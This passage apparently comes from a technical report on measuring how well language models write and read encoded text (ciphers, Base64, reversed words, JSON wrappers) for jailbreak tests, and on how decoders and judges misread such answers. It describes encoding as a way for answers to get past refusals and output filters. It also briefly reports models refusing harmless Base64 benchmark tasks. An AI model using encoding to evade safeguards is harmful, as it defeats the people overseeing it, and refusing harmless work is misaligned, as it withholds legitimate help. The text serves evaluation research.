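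Deleting every command from the LaTeX source damages the answer in other ways. LaTeX numbers list steps automatically from `\item` commands, so a decoder that deletes them removes the numbering but keeps later references such as "repeat step 2". Deleting commands can also change quantities in formulas. For example, LaTeX writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`, so a decoder that strips the command and its braces turns half a cup of milk into 12 cups.

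### Reversed words in two fields

Combining a wrapper with a change of word order can produce an error that leaves no trace. Word reversal turns "Boil the water. Add the tea." into "tea. the Add water. the Boil". Suppose the model then splits the result over two JSON fields:

`{"a": "tea. the Add", "b": "water. the Boil"}`

A decoder that joins the fields into one string and then reverses the words recovers the recipe. A decoder that reverses the words in each field separately gets "Add the tea." from the first and "Boil the water." from the second, which puts the steps in the wrong order.

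The same thing happens with any text. Let u and v be the two halves of the plain answer and r the reversal of word order. Reversing the whole answer also exchanges the halves:

r(u v) = r(v) r(u)

Suppose the model reverses an answer uv, and r(x) is the reversal of x. The model puts r(v) in one field and r(u) in the next. Decoding the fields separately gives r(r(v)) r(r(u)) = vu, so each half is correct but the halves are in the wrong order. With ten fields, all ten pieces would come back in reverse order.

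If the split falls in the middle of a sentence, a reader would probably notice the fault, since the fields "tea. the" and "Add water. the Boil" would decode separately to "the tea. Boil the water. Add". A split between sentences, which is the natural place for one, gives fluent text, so a judge has no reason to suspect a decoding fault. A judge assessing whether the instructions would work may then reject a correct answer because the decoder changed the order of the steps.

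Joining first isn't always right either. A model might divide the answer into fields and only then reverse the words in each:

`{"a": "water. the Boil", "b": "tea. the Add"}`

Here, decoding the fields separately gives the right recipe, and joining them first swaps the steps. The tester may have specified the order of the operations, but the output doesn't show whether the model followed it. The fields "tea. the Add" and "water. the Boil" correctly encode "Boil the water. Add the tea." if the model reversed the answer before dividing it, and "Add the tea. Boil the water." if it divided the answer first. A person can guess which recipe is sensible, but may have no basis for guessing when the steps make sense in either order.

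Both decoders also assume that field "a" comes before field "b", which the JSON standards do not guarantee. Bray defines a JSON object, the structure in curly brackets, as "an unordered collection", and notes that software libraries differ in whether they reveal the order of its fields. TC39 attaches no significance to the order either. In practice many libraries, including Python's own, keep the fields as written. With a library that rearranges them, even a decoder that correctly joins before reversing can join the pieces in the wrong order. Bray defines an array, JSON's list in square brackets, as an ordered sequence, so an array is safer when an answer has to be in several parts.

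The model provider's software can also affect the order of keys. According to documentation quoted in a developer's forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, OpenAI follows the order the developer specifies, while Google sorts keys alphabetically by default, which would put "finish" before "start". Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (November 2025) announced better adherence to the developer's order. A decoder that looks up agreed key names instead of relying on position avoids the problem with either company.

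### What a schema guarantees

Testers who use a model through a provider's API can often make it answer in a set format by supplying a schema, which lists the permitted keys and the type of value under each. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema at that point, and the model chooses from the rest.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says the model will always follow the supplied schema, so it won't omit a required key or invent a value outside a fixed list. The guide also says programs can detect safety refusals, which is useful in a jailbreak test because a decoder might otherwise pass on a refusal as an ordinary answer. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported a perfect score on the company's own tests of complex schemas, compared with less than 40% for an older model without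 the feature.

A schema with a single string field called "text" would remove most of the ambiguity in the tea examples. The decoder would always read the same field, and the model could not split the answer over several fields. But the schema would accept any string in that field, whether it was the correctly reversed recipe, half of it, the recipe in plain English or a cipher with the wrong shift.

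The guarantee also covers only schemas that the software accepts. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six systems for constrained decoding. On a set of hard schemas, OpenAI's system accepted only 9% but produced valid output for all of those. Guidance, an open-source system, accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41% of the full hard set. The two systems ran on different models, so the figures don't rank them fairly. Without any enforcement, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 90% of the schemas in the simplest group reported, which describe calls to software functions, and with 13% of the hard set. A single text field is far simpler than most of these schemas, so a jailbreak tester should expect much better compliance.

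Larger recent models mostly produce the right shape when the schema is merely part of the prompt. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models 5,000 questions about text passages and asked for answers in a specified JSON form. The median model complied with the schema 97.5% of the time, yet the best model got only 83.0% of the individual values exactly right. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer is "American". Some errors must also come from misreading the passage, which has nothing to do with JSON. Even so, a tester who checked only that the JSON was valid would have missed all of them. (The researchers work for a company whose own model is in the ranking.)

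In a smaller test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues also had the provider enforce the schema. Compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Testers should therefore validate the output even when enforcement is on.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often valid JSON has the right content on a simpler task. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the schema enforced. With enforcement, every output was valid, but the share that matched the order exactly ranged from 2.0% for the weakest model to 81.3% for the strongest. For "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", one model wrote a valid order for two bowls with avocado. Li's standard is strict, and leaving out a default size counts as a failure. The orders are artificial and the menu has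 seven items, so the percentages are weak evidence about real restaurants, but they show that valid JSON can often have the wrong content.

Enforcing the schema can even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave 1,000 simple problems to each of three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters). When JSON was requested only in the prompt, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% had the right answer. Enforcement raised validity to 100% but cut correct answers to 11.0%. In a separate test with 200 requests for calendar entries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model always produced valid objects, with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut its accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes but got the other details right.

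In the prompt-only results of Ray's main test, 19.7% of outputs had the right answer, but only 12.0% had it in a form that the receiving program could use. Almost two-fifths of the correct answers were therefore unusable because of their format. A more tolerant decoder might have recovered many of them.

Evidence on whether enforcement harms content is mixed. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a study of mathematical answers in JSON, also found that enforcement lowered performance in several settings. But Geng and colleagues found that enforcement with Guidance raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 3.3 to 3.7 percentage points on three reasoning tasks. Their format had a field for reasoning before the answer, while Ray's minimal schema had only an answer field. The larger model or the space to reason could explain the difference, but the two studies do not separate these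 causes.

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and having a program format the answer afterwards. A jailbreak tester can't do this, because the test examines how the model behaves when it must write the answer in an altered form. Enforcing a schema instead makes decoding more reliable, but the model may give a worse answer than it would without one. Testers should therefore treat results with and without enforcement as separate test conditions and report which one applied.

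### Extraction errors in ordinary benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics have a milder version of the same problem. The model writes a paragraph, and a program has to find the letter or number that is the model's final answer. Because these questions have known answers, researchers can count how often the program extracts an answer incorrectly.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, did this for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, which they extracted with regular expressions (character patterns that a program searches for). A large language model separately marked the full responses as right or wrong. Its marks agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments, so they are a reasonable standard for comparison.

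Llama-3 70B, the largest Llama tested, wrote more than 60% of its answers to open mathematics problems in a form that the patterns could not read. The program underestimated its accuracy by 30.4 percentage points, of which 29.0 came from these failures. On multiple-choice questions, the program found nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's answers but failed to match many of them with the correct one, as might happen if a model writes "B) Paris" where the program expects "B". The model's measured accuracy fell by 23.8 points and it dropped about 18 places in the ranking. Only 0.5 of those points came from unreadable answers, so a tester who counted only unreadable answers would have missed nearly all of the error.

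The errors also varied greatly between models. On the same multiple-choice questions, the program measured all four Gemma-3 models almost correctly. In a jailbreak comparison, one model could likewise appear safer than another because the decoder fails more often on the first model's formatting.

Very small differences in formatting can cause such failures. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available program for scoring mathematics answers in several languages. The program treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and removes the zeros after it, so a German answer of 5.000, meaning five thousand, could become 5. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, many of the failures came from missing spaces.

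Researchers have to decide what to do with an answer they cannot extract. *ABCD* substitutes a random choice, which would be right one time in ten on a question with ten options. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts the answer as wrong because it treats following the required format as partly a test of ability in the language. After it improved its extraction patterns for Korean, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model, and the remaining responses contained no valid final answer. The extraction program, not the models, had therefore caused some of the earlier failures.

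More tolerant patterns can instead extract something that is not the answer. A program that accepts any number in the response may pick up one from the model's working. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) notes this risk, but a manual check of every item found no such error. Similarly, in jailbreak tests, a decoder that joins strings together can add titles, warnings or code comments to the answer before the judge reads it.

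Many evaluators now use a language model as well as patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a program that tries five patterns in turn, then gives the question and response to GPT-4o-mini. If the two disagree, the program uses the model's choice. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, tested a model-based extractor on 100 responses. GPT-4o flagged five extractions as doubtful, and a human reviewer checked those five and ten of the others. The reviewer found one clear error and one ambiguous case, so the accuracy is 98% to 99% if the extractor was right on the 85 responses the reviewer didn't check. The clear error occurred because the model changed its answer partway through its response and the extractor kept the earlier one.

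That result is encouraging, but extracting a long answer from a wrapper is harder than finding a letter or filling in a short logical form. The extractor has to decide whether each title, comment and warning belongs to the answer, and it has no list of valid options to check its choice against.

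## How accurately do models write and read encoded text?

Recent models handle short passages in common codes fairly well. But jailbreak tests require long answers, and even a small error rate usually produces at least one mistake in a long answer. How much damage a mistake does depends on the code.

### What one slip costs

In a letter cipher, a mistake in one letter doesn't affect the others. For example, the Caesar cipher turns "Add the tea." into "Dgg wkh whd." If the model gets one letter wrong or leaves it out, only that letter is wrong or missing in the decoded text.

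Base64 packs three bytes into four characters, so its characters don't line up with the letters of the text. The table shows what happens to the same sentence.

| What the model writes | Slip | What the decoder returns |
|---|---|---|
| QWRkIHRoZSB0ZWEu | None | Add the tea. |
| QWRlIHRoZSB0ZWEu | Fourth character wrong | Ade the tea. |
| QnRkIHRoZSB0ZWEu | Second character wrong | Btd the tea. |
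| QWRkHRoZSB0ZWEu | Fifth character missing | "Add", then unprintable characters and the stray letters H, X and K |

The first and last characters in each group of four hold bits from only one byte, so an error there spoils one letter. Each of the two middle characters holds bits from two bytes, so an error there can spoil two letters. A missing character does far more harm, because the decoder then groups all the later characters wrongly. A strict decoder would reject the last string because its length is not a multiple of four.

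Other codes fall between these extremes:

| Code | One wrong character | One missing character |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar, ROT13, Atbash, reversal of the whole text | One wrong letter | One missing letter |
| Prefix rotation | One wrong letter | One word with its letters out of order |
| "@" between letters, decoded by position | At most one wrong letter | Damage up to the end of the word |
| Morse code | One wrong letter | One wrong letter, or two letters merged if the gap between them is missing |
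| Binary with a space after each byte | One wrong character | One damaged character |
| Binary without spaces | One wrong character | Damage to the end of the text |
| Base64 | One or two wrong bytes | Damage to the end of the text |

Spaces limit the damage from a missing character because the decoder can restart at each one. If the model leaves out one "@" and writes "b@re@a@d", a decoder that keeps the odd-numbered characters returns "br@@" but reads the next word correctly. The cruder decoder that deletes every "@" recovers "bread".

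If a model writes each character correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless text of n characters is

P(no error) = pⁿ

If a model gets each character right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, a 1,000-character text has about a 37% chance of being error-free. Base64 needs 1,336 characters to encode 1,000 bytes, which lowers the chance to 26%. For 95% of 1,000-character texts to be error-free, the model could make only about one error in every 19,500 characters.

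A text can contain errors and still be useful. At 99.9% accuracy, a 1,000-letter Caesar answer contains one wrong letter on average, which a judge would hardly notice. But if every error in a 1,000-character Base64 string is a missing character, the decoder can be sure to recover only the part before the first error. At the same accuracy, that part averages about 63% of the string.

The formula is a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult texts. If a model makes most of its errors in a few answers, more of its answers will be flawless than its average accuracy would suggest.

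### From plain text to code

*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, measures how well models write and read Base64. It covers 34 types of data, from common words, web addresses and error messages to long random strings. Each model had to encode and decode 50 samples of each type, which makes 3,400 tasks per model. The models answered without tools or reasoning, except that OpenAI's GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting because its reasoning could not be switched off completely.

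The score is based on the Levenshtein distance L(s, t), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable. The usual formula is

similarity = 1 − L(s, t) / (length of the longer string)

"Ade the tea." differs from "Add the tea." by one character out of 12, so its similarity is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. To score an encoding, a program decodes it and compares the result with the original text. If the decoding fails, the model gets zero, even if it left out only one character. The developer notes that models may therefore encode somewhat better than their scores indicate. The rule doesn't affect the share of perfect answers, because an encoding that can't be decoded already contains an error.

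Across encoding and decoding combined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7% and GPT-5 got 65.8%. Counting answers with a similarity of at least 0.95 as correct raises the two Claude scores to 91.6% and 89.7%, so many of the failures were close to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at encoding. These averages weight all 34 data types equally, and a set with fewer random strings would have produced higher averages.

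Nearly all the models could encode common words and technical text. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, could encode some common words but little else. Random strings are harder because the model can't rely on pieces of Base64 that it has seen before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 42% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would be about 99.3% accurate per character and would encode about 0.5% of 800-character strings perfectly. It got one such string right, which is 2% if there were 50 of them, fairly close to the estimate. No model correctly encoded the longest strings, of about 1,700 and 3,200 characters.

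Jailbreak answers are mostly English prose, which should be easier than random characters, but they are often longer than 130 characters. The benchmark's models are also no longer the newest. The developer left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 because they refused too many tasks or set off Anthropic's output filters, even though the benchmark used only harmless dummy data. A test of skill can therefore end up measuring refusals.

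Much of the difficulty with codes that rearrange letters comes from how models read text. Most models process tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so they have no direct access to the letters inside. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares these models with models that read one byte at a time. When swapping letters within a word, the token-based models scored between 3.2% and 18.0%, and the byte-based models scored at least 99.5%. When swapping whole words, both kinds scored above 94%. This suggests that a token-based model should be much better at reversing the order of words than at reversing the letters in each word.

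The errors can be systematic. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), a very small model with 816 million parameters had to spell words backwards and got none right. It usually wrote the word forwards, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". Current large models are far more capable, but if a model skips the reversal and writes a readable answer, the decoder reverses the letters and passes nonsense to the judge.

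Larger models have trouble with letters too. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on exact string tasks. Without a reasoning stage, the models counted the letters of an English word correctly 97.7% of the time if the word was a single token, but only 46.2% if it took six or more. The hardest task was to copy the part of a long text between two given character positions, and the best model succeeded in 6.75% of cases. Most encoding is easier, because the model can work through the text from left to right without knowing each character's position.

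How often a code appears on the internet also affects how well models write it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Versions of the code differ only in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. GPT-4 wrote the most common version correctly 42% of the time, and its accuracy on rarer versions fell as low as 23%. Its accuracy at reading them did not differ significantly. This seems reasonable, since a reader can drop an unfamiliar ending, but a writer has to produce it. The scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because many codes that testers invent are rare or entirely new.

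### From code to plain text

Most of the models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of the 130-character random strings and perfectly encoded 42%. It was also the only model to decode any random strings of 800 characters or more. A few models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2, encoded better than they decoded.

Decoding may be easier because its result is usually ordinary language, which models have learned to predict. McCoy and colleagues designed their experiments around this idea. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-4 on ordinary sentences and on unlikely ones:

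| Task for GPT-4 in 2023 | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode ROT13 | 51% | 13% |
| Encode in ROT13 | 21% | 11% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |

Word reversal is its own inverse, so the last row also indicates roughly how well the model could write reversed text. A reversed sentence is an improbable string of words, so 53% is a better guide to writing accuracy than 97%.

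These scores depend on each item having one correct answer. The shuffled words of a sentence may fit together sensibly in several orders. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A test of word reversal doesn't need this restriction, because reversing the words can produce only one order.

When decoding ROT13, GPT-4 often replaced unlikely words with likely ones. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word to something grammatical but unlikely, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the likely word more often than the correct one. If a tester uses a model as the decoder, the model may repair spelling mistakes, which helps, but it may also silently change an unusual name or quantity.

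The cipher's popularity mattered even more. The researchers told each model how far the letters had moved and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one place and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common on the internet, and below 3% on each of the other 22. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of two is no harder than a shift of three.

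When GPT-4 could not read a cipher, it often wrote fluent English anyway. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of ten, it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It also picked up words from its instructions, turning "This decision" into "This decryption" in a sentence with a shift of two. A program using the wrong shift returns obvious nonsense, but a judge cannot tell that a model's fluent sentence is a decoding failure.

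In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same two effects when they tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on ten codes. They used 20 harmless sentences and 20 versions in which random characters replaced the original ones. The models decoded 44.7% of the items in common codes such as Base64 and ROT13, 24.6% in less common codes and 16.3% in codes the researchers had invented. Base64 was the easiest, at 61.3%. Random characters lowered the success rate by an average of 22.75 percentage points. Many failed answers were still close to the original sentence, so the rate of exact decoding understates how much the models understood.

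Larni and colleagues, however, often found random strings easier for models than English. Their tasks included counting letters, where guessing a likely word doesn't help. Random strings also break into shorter tokens (1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English), which makes individual letters easier to tell apart. Decoding a cipher involves both telling letters apart and guessing likely words, and in the cipher studies, English helped with guessing more than its longer tokens hurt.

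Results for 2026 models are still mixed. In August 2026, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran a set of everyday tests on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten of the tests each used a single encoded word. One prompt gave the rule f(x) = 25 − x, which is the Atbash cipher written as a formula, and the encoded word HOZBVW, which stands for SLAYED. The models had no tools. They averaged between 50% and 60% on these ten tests, which is surprisingly low for single words and models this recent.

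That average includes weak models, and the scoring was strict. An answer had to match the expected word exactly and arrive within five minutes. The best models must have done better. Ciphers were one of four sets of text-only tests, and GPT-5.5 averaged 90% over the four, so it must have scored about 60% or more on ciphers even if it was perfect on the other three. Ten words are too few to compare models precisely.

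All these tests specify which code the model should use. Without that information, the task can be much harder. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to recover text in which every letter had been replaced, without being given the substitution rule or the original language. It scored below 5, close to random, on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. Jailbreak testers choose the code themselves, so they can always give a decoder the rule.

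### Reasoning and code tools

A model that works through a cipher letter by letter makes fewer mistakes than one that answers at once. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words encoded with every possible shift cipher. Answering directly, it got nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to write out each letter in turn, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

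Even with the steps, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from only 26% for nonsense words to 70% for common ones. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts above 20, apparently because the model could move a few letters forward instead of many letters back. It also had a peak at 13, the most familiar shift. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it was combining real step-by-step work with memory and guessing.

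OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier experiments on a preview version of o1. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences in a shift cipher and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. It was about equally accurate at shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were common sentences, but more accurate at 13, the common shift, when they were less probable. Even where accuracy was the same, it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare shift. A limit on reasoning length could therefore make a rare code look harder than it is.

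*CipherBank* (2025) also found a significant gap between ordinary chat models and reasoning models on classical ciphers, and significant limitations in the reasoning models' abilities.

Newer results suggest that reasoning does not help with every string task. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on identifying palindromes. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Reasoning barely changed Gemma4-31B's scores on tasks where they were already nearly perfect. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to benefit on several tasks, but that comparison is weak because its "non-thinking" mode did not stop it from reasoning. These tasks require only a count, a yes or no, or a short string, and reasoning may help more when a model has to encode a whole paragraph.

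Code tools should help most. A model that can run Python can produce exact Base64 in a line or two, and the same is true of nearly every code in Huang's catalogue. Neither Base64Bench nor GardenBench allowed tools, so their scores are little evidence of how accurate a model with tools would be. McCoy and colleagues suggest running Python as one way to overcome the errors they found.

Errors could still occur with a tool, because the model has to copy the program's output into its answer unless the software passes it directly to the user. Dropping a character from a long Base64 string while copying does the same damage as dropping it while encoding. A tool also changes what the test measures, because the model has to give the program a plain version of its answer first. The model may refuse at that point, or a filter may detect the content. The same can happen if the model drafts a plain answer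 while reasoning. A success rate for encoded answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether the model could reason or use tools.

### Copying a string and composing an answer

In all the encoding tests above, the researchers chose the text. They gave the model a string s, used a program to compute the correct code f(s), and checked whether the model's output y was the same:

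y = f(s)

In a jailbreak test, the model has to compose an answer and encode it at the same time. If the intended answer is a and the encoding function is f, the model's output y is correctly encoded when y = f(a). But the tester sees only y, because the model may never write a in plain text, so there is no reference text to compare with the decoded answer.

Suppose a model uses the Caesar cipher to answer a question about storing bread, and the decoder returns "Keep it in a bin." The model may have meant that, or it may have meant "tin" and written "elq" instead of "wlq". Both answers make sense, so the output doesn't show which one the model intended. The Caesar decoder can't flag the slip, since it accepts any string of letters. Base64 exposes some mistakes, because a string of the wrong length must contain one. Counting such strings gives a minimum number of errors, but it misses every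 slip that still decodes.

The same problem affects numbers. If a decoded recipe gives a steeping time of 40 minutes for tea, the model may have made an encoding error or may know little about tea. The tester can easily tell these causes apart when the model is copying a text, because the tester knows the original time was 4 minutes.

Copying scores may be too low or too high as an estimate of how well models encode their own answers. They may be too low because many copying tests include random strings or odd sentences, and models often replace unlikely words with likely ones. A model composing its own answer would mostly choose likely words anyway. The scores may be too high because a model that is copying can look back at the plain text at every step, whereas a model composing an answer has only an encoded record of what it has written so far. This can affect the quality of both the answer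 and the encoding.

When a question has one short correct answer, testers have a reference text even though the model has to find the answer itself. For example, if a tester asks for the capital of France in Base64, a program can check whether the output is exactly "UGFyaXM=". But a five-letter answer is weak evidence of how often the model would make errors in an answer of several paragraphs.

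## Can a model undo its own transformation?

In a round-trip test, a model encodes a text and decodes its own output, and a program compares the result with the original. This checks whether the model's decoding reverses its encoding, and it needs no separate answer key. A jailbreak test that decodes with a program uses only the model's encoding, so the two tests can give opposite results.

### Success in each direction

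Let E(s) be the performed transformation, meaning what the model writes when told to apply f to the text s. Let B(t) be what it writes when told to undo f on the string t. Researchers can then check four different conditions:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Encoding | E(s) = f(s) |
| Decoding | B(f(s)) = s |
| Round trip | B(E(s)) = s |
| Program as decoder | f⁻¹(E(s)) = s |

If a model encodes and decodes a text correctly, and always gives the same output for the same input, it can also recover that text from its own encoding. But benchmarks report averages, and the model may succeed on different texts in each direction. A model that encodes 90 out of 100 texts correctly and decodes 90 correctly may do both on as few as 80. If it encodes 60 correctly and decodes 50, it may do both on as few as 10.

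Closed models show a similar gap on questions of logic. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations of a question in only 60.3% of cases. Turning on its reasoning raised consistency to 85.4%. Rewording a question differs from encoding a text, but the result shows that a high score on single items can be poor evidence of success on several related ones.

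### Four compression algorithms

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct test of encoding and decoding. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses four algorithms that shorten a text without losing information. The simplest, run-length encoding, replaces each run of a character with the character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2". LZW replaces repeated strings with numbers from a dictionary it builds as it reads. Huffman coding gives common characters short strings of bits and rare characters longer ones. Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.

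The benchmark has 250 inputs, which range from repeated letters to server logs, configuration files and small tables. The model sees the source code of an encoder or a decoder and has to work out the result without running the code. In half the tasks, it gets the program for the opposite direction, such as only the encoder when it has to recover the original text.

Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, and no closed frontier models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did best overall. The table gives the share of inputs for which at least one of QwQ-32B's five attempts was correct when it had the program for the direction being tested. The last two columns are for a version the researchers trained further on worked examples.

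| Algorithm | Encoding | Decoding | Encoding after training | Decoding after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 12.6% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic coding | 27.6% | 2.3% | 78.6% | 30.8% |
| Huffman coding | 0% | 7.9% | 0% | 35.0% |

On run-length encoding, QwQ-32B's best-of-five scores imply that it succeeded in both directions on between 10.8% and 53.2% of the inputs. Best-of-five scoring also overstates how well the model would do in a jailbreak test, where the tester usually decodes the one answer that the model gave. With one attempt, it scored 32.0% for encoding and 26.1% for decoding, so it may not have succeeded in both directions on any input. Maveli and colleagues write that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the combined round trip. This is plausible, but they score the tasks separately and publish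 no rate for the combination.

None of the 15 models produced a correct Huffman code when given the full encoder program. To do so, a model has to build a tree from the character counts, read off a string of bits for each character and pack the bits into bytes. Decoding is easier because the model receives the table of codes and only has to follow it.

The benchmark's "exact match" score ignores capitalization and spaces at the ends of a string, much like Huang's standard, and accepts any number within 0.001 of the correct one. This tolerance matters for arithmetic coding, which narrows an interval with every character and returns the midpoint. With four equally common characters, a text of five characters narrows the interval to 1/1024, which is less than 0.001. The benchmark can therefore count an encoding as exact when the number would decode to a different text.

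The 2.3% for decoding may be too harsh for a related reason. The researchers' printed program stores the result as a 64-bit number, which can take at most 2⁶⁴ values. The decoder gets this number and a count of each character. But the characters of a 100-character log line can usually be arranged in far more than 2⁶⁴ ways, so most such lines must share their number with other arrangements of the same characters. The transformation is lossy for those lines, so no model could decode them reliably.

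QwQ-32B could also criticise and revise its own answers in two rounds. On a sample of the arithmetic-coding tasks, the first round produced measurable gains and the second added little. The procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, so a later revision could not replace it with a wrong one. A jailbreak tester has no correct answer to compare with, so self-revision would probably help less in jailbreak tests.

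The further training used 87 to 98 worked examples per algorithm. It substantially improved results on run-length encoding and LZW, but the Huffman encoding score stayed at zero and the gap between the two directions of arithmetic coding remained wide. The size of these gains is uncertain because the test set appears to have been very small. Two arithmetic-coding scores, 30.77% and 23.08%, match 4 and 3 correct answers out of 13.

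Most transformations in Huang's catalogue are easier than these algorithms. A Caesar cipher treats every letter the same way, whereas LZW requires the model to maintain an accurate dictionary as it reads. Run-length encoding is the algorithm most similar to Huang's transformations, because it resembles tripling vowels. Nearly every model could handle run-length encoding on short strings such as "QWERTYUIOP", but none could handle it on a long string of random characters. The low scores on these algorithms are therefore not good evidence of how models would do on ciphers, especially larger models.

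### Documents edited and restored

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a different kind of round-trip test for larger models, in which 19 models had to edit real documents and then reverse the edits. The study, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then receives the files and has to merge them into one ledger in date order.

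Each step took place in a new session. This is essential in a round trip because if the original text is still in the conversation, the model can copy it instead of decoding.

The models made ten consecutive round trips, or 20 steps. After each round trip, a program split the document into its parts and compared them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the cooking steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but writing 800 g does.

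| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten | Runs that lost at least 10 points in the first round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% |

These three newer models lost about a quarter of the content by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. The scores after one round trip are more relevant to a jailbreak test, in which the model encodes an answer only once. Those scores are averages, though, and most round trips left the document nearly intact while a few destroyed a large part of it. These large losses account for about 80% of all the damage. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

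Scores were much higher for documents of about 1,000 tokens than for those of 10,000. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on the short documents and 59.9 on the long ones. Giving four of the models tools for handling files and running code did not help, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. This is weak evidence against using tools for ciphers, because Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do, and most of Huang's transformations are tasks of that kind.

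### Keeping a record of what was lost

Some of these edits would lose information by themselves. For example, if a model rearranges the sections of a report, nothing in the new version shows the old order. Laban and colleagues solve this by telling the model to save the original order in a separate file, which it can read when it reverses the edit.

In symbols, the model produces a pair instead of a single text:

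F(s) = (f(s), r(s))

where r(s) is the record. F is invertible as long as any two texts with the same f(s) have different records. Take alternating capitals, which turn both "US" and "us" into "Us". With a note of which letters were capitals in the original ("1, 2" for the first and "none" for the second), a decoder can restore either one.

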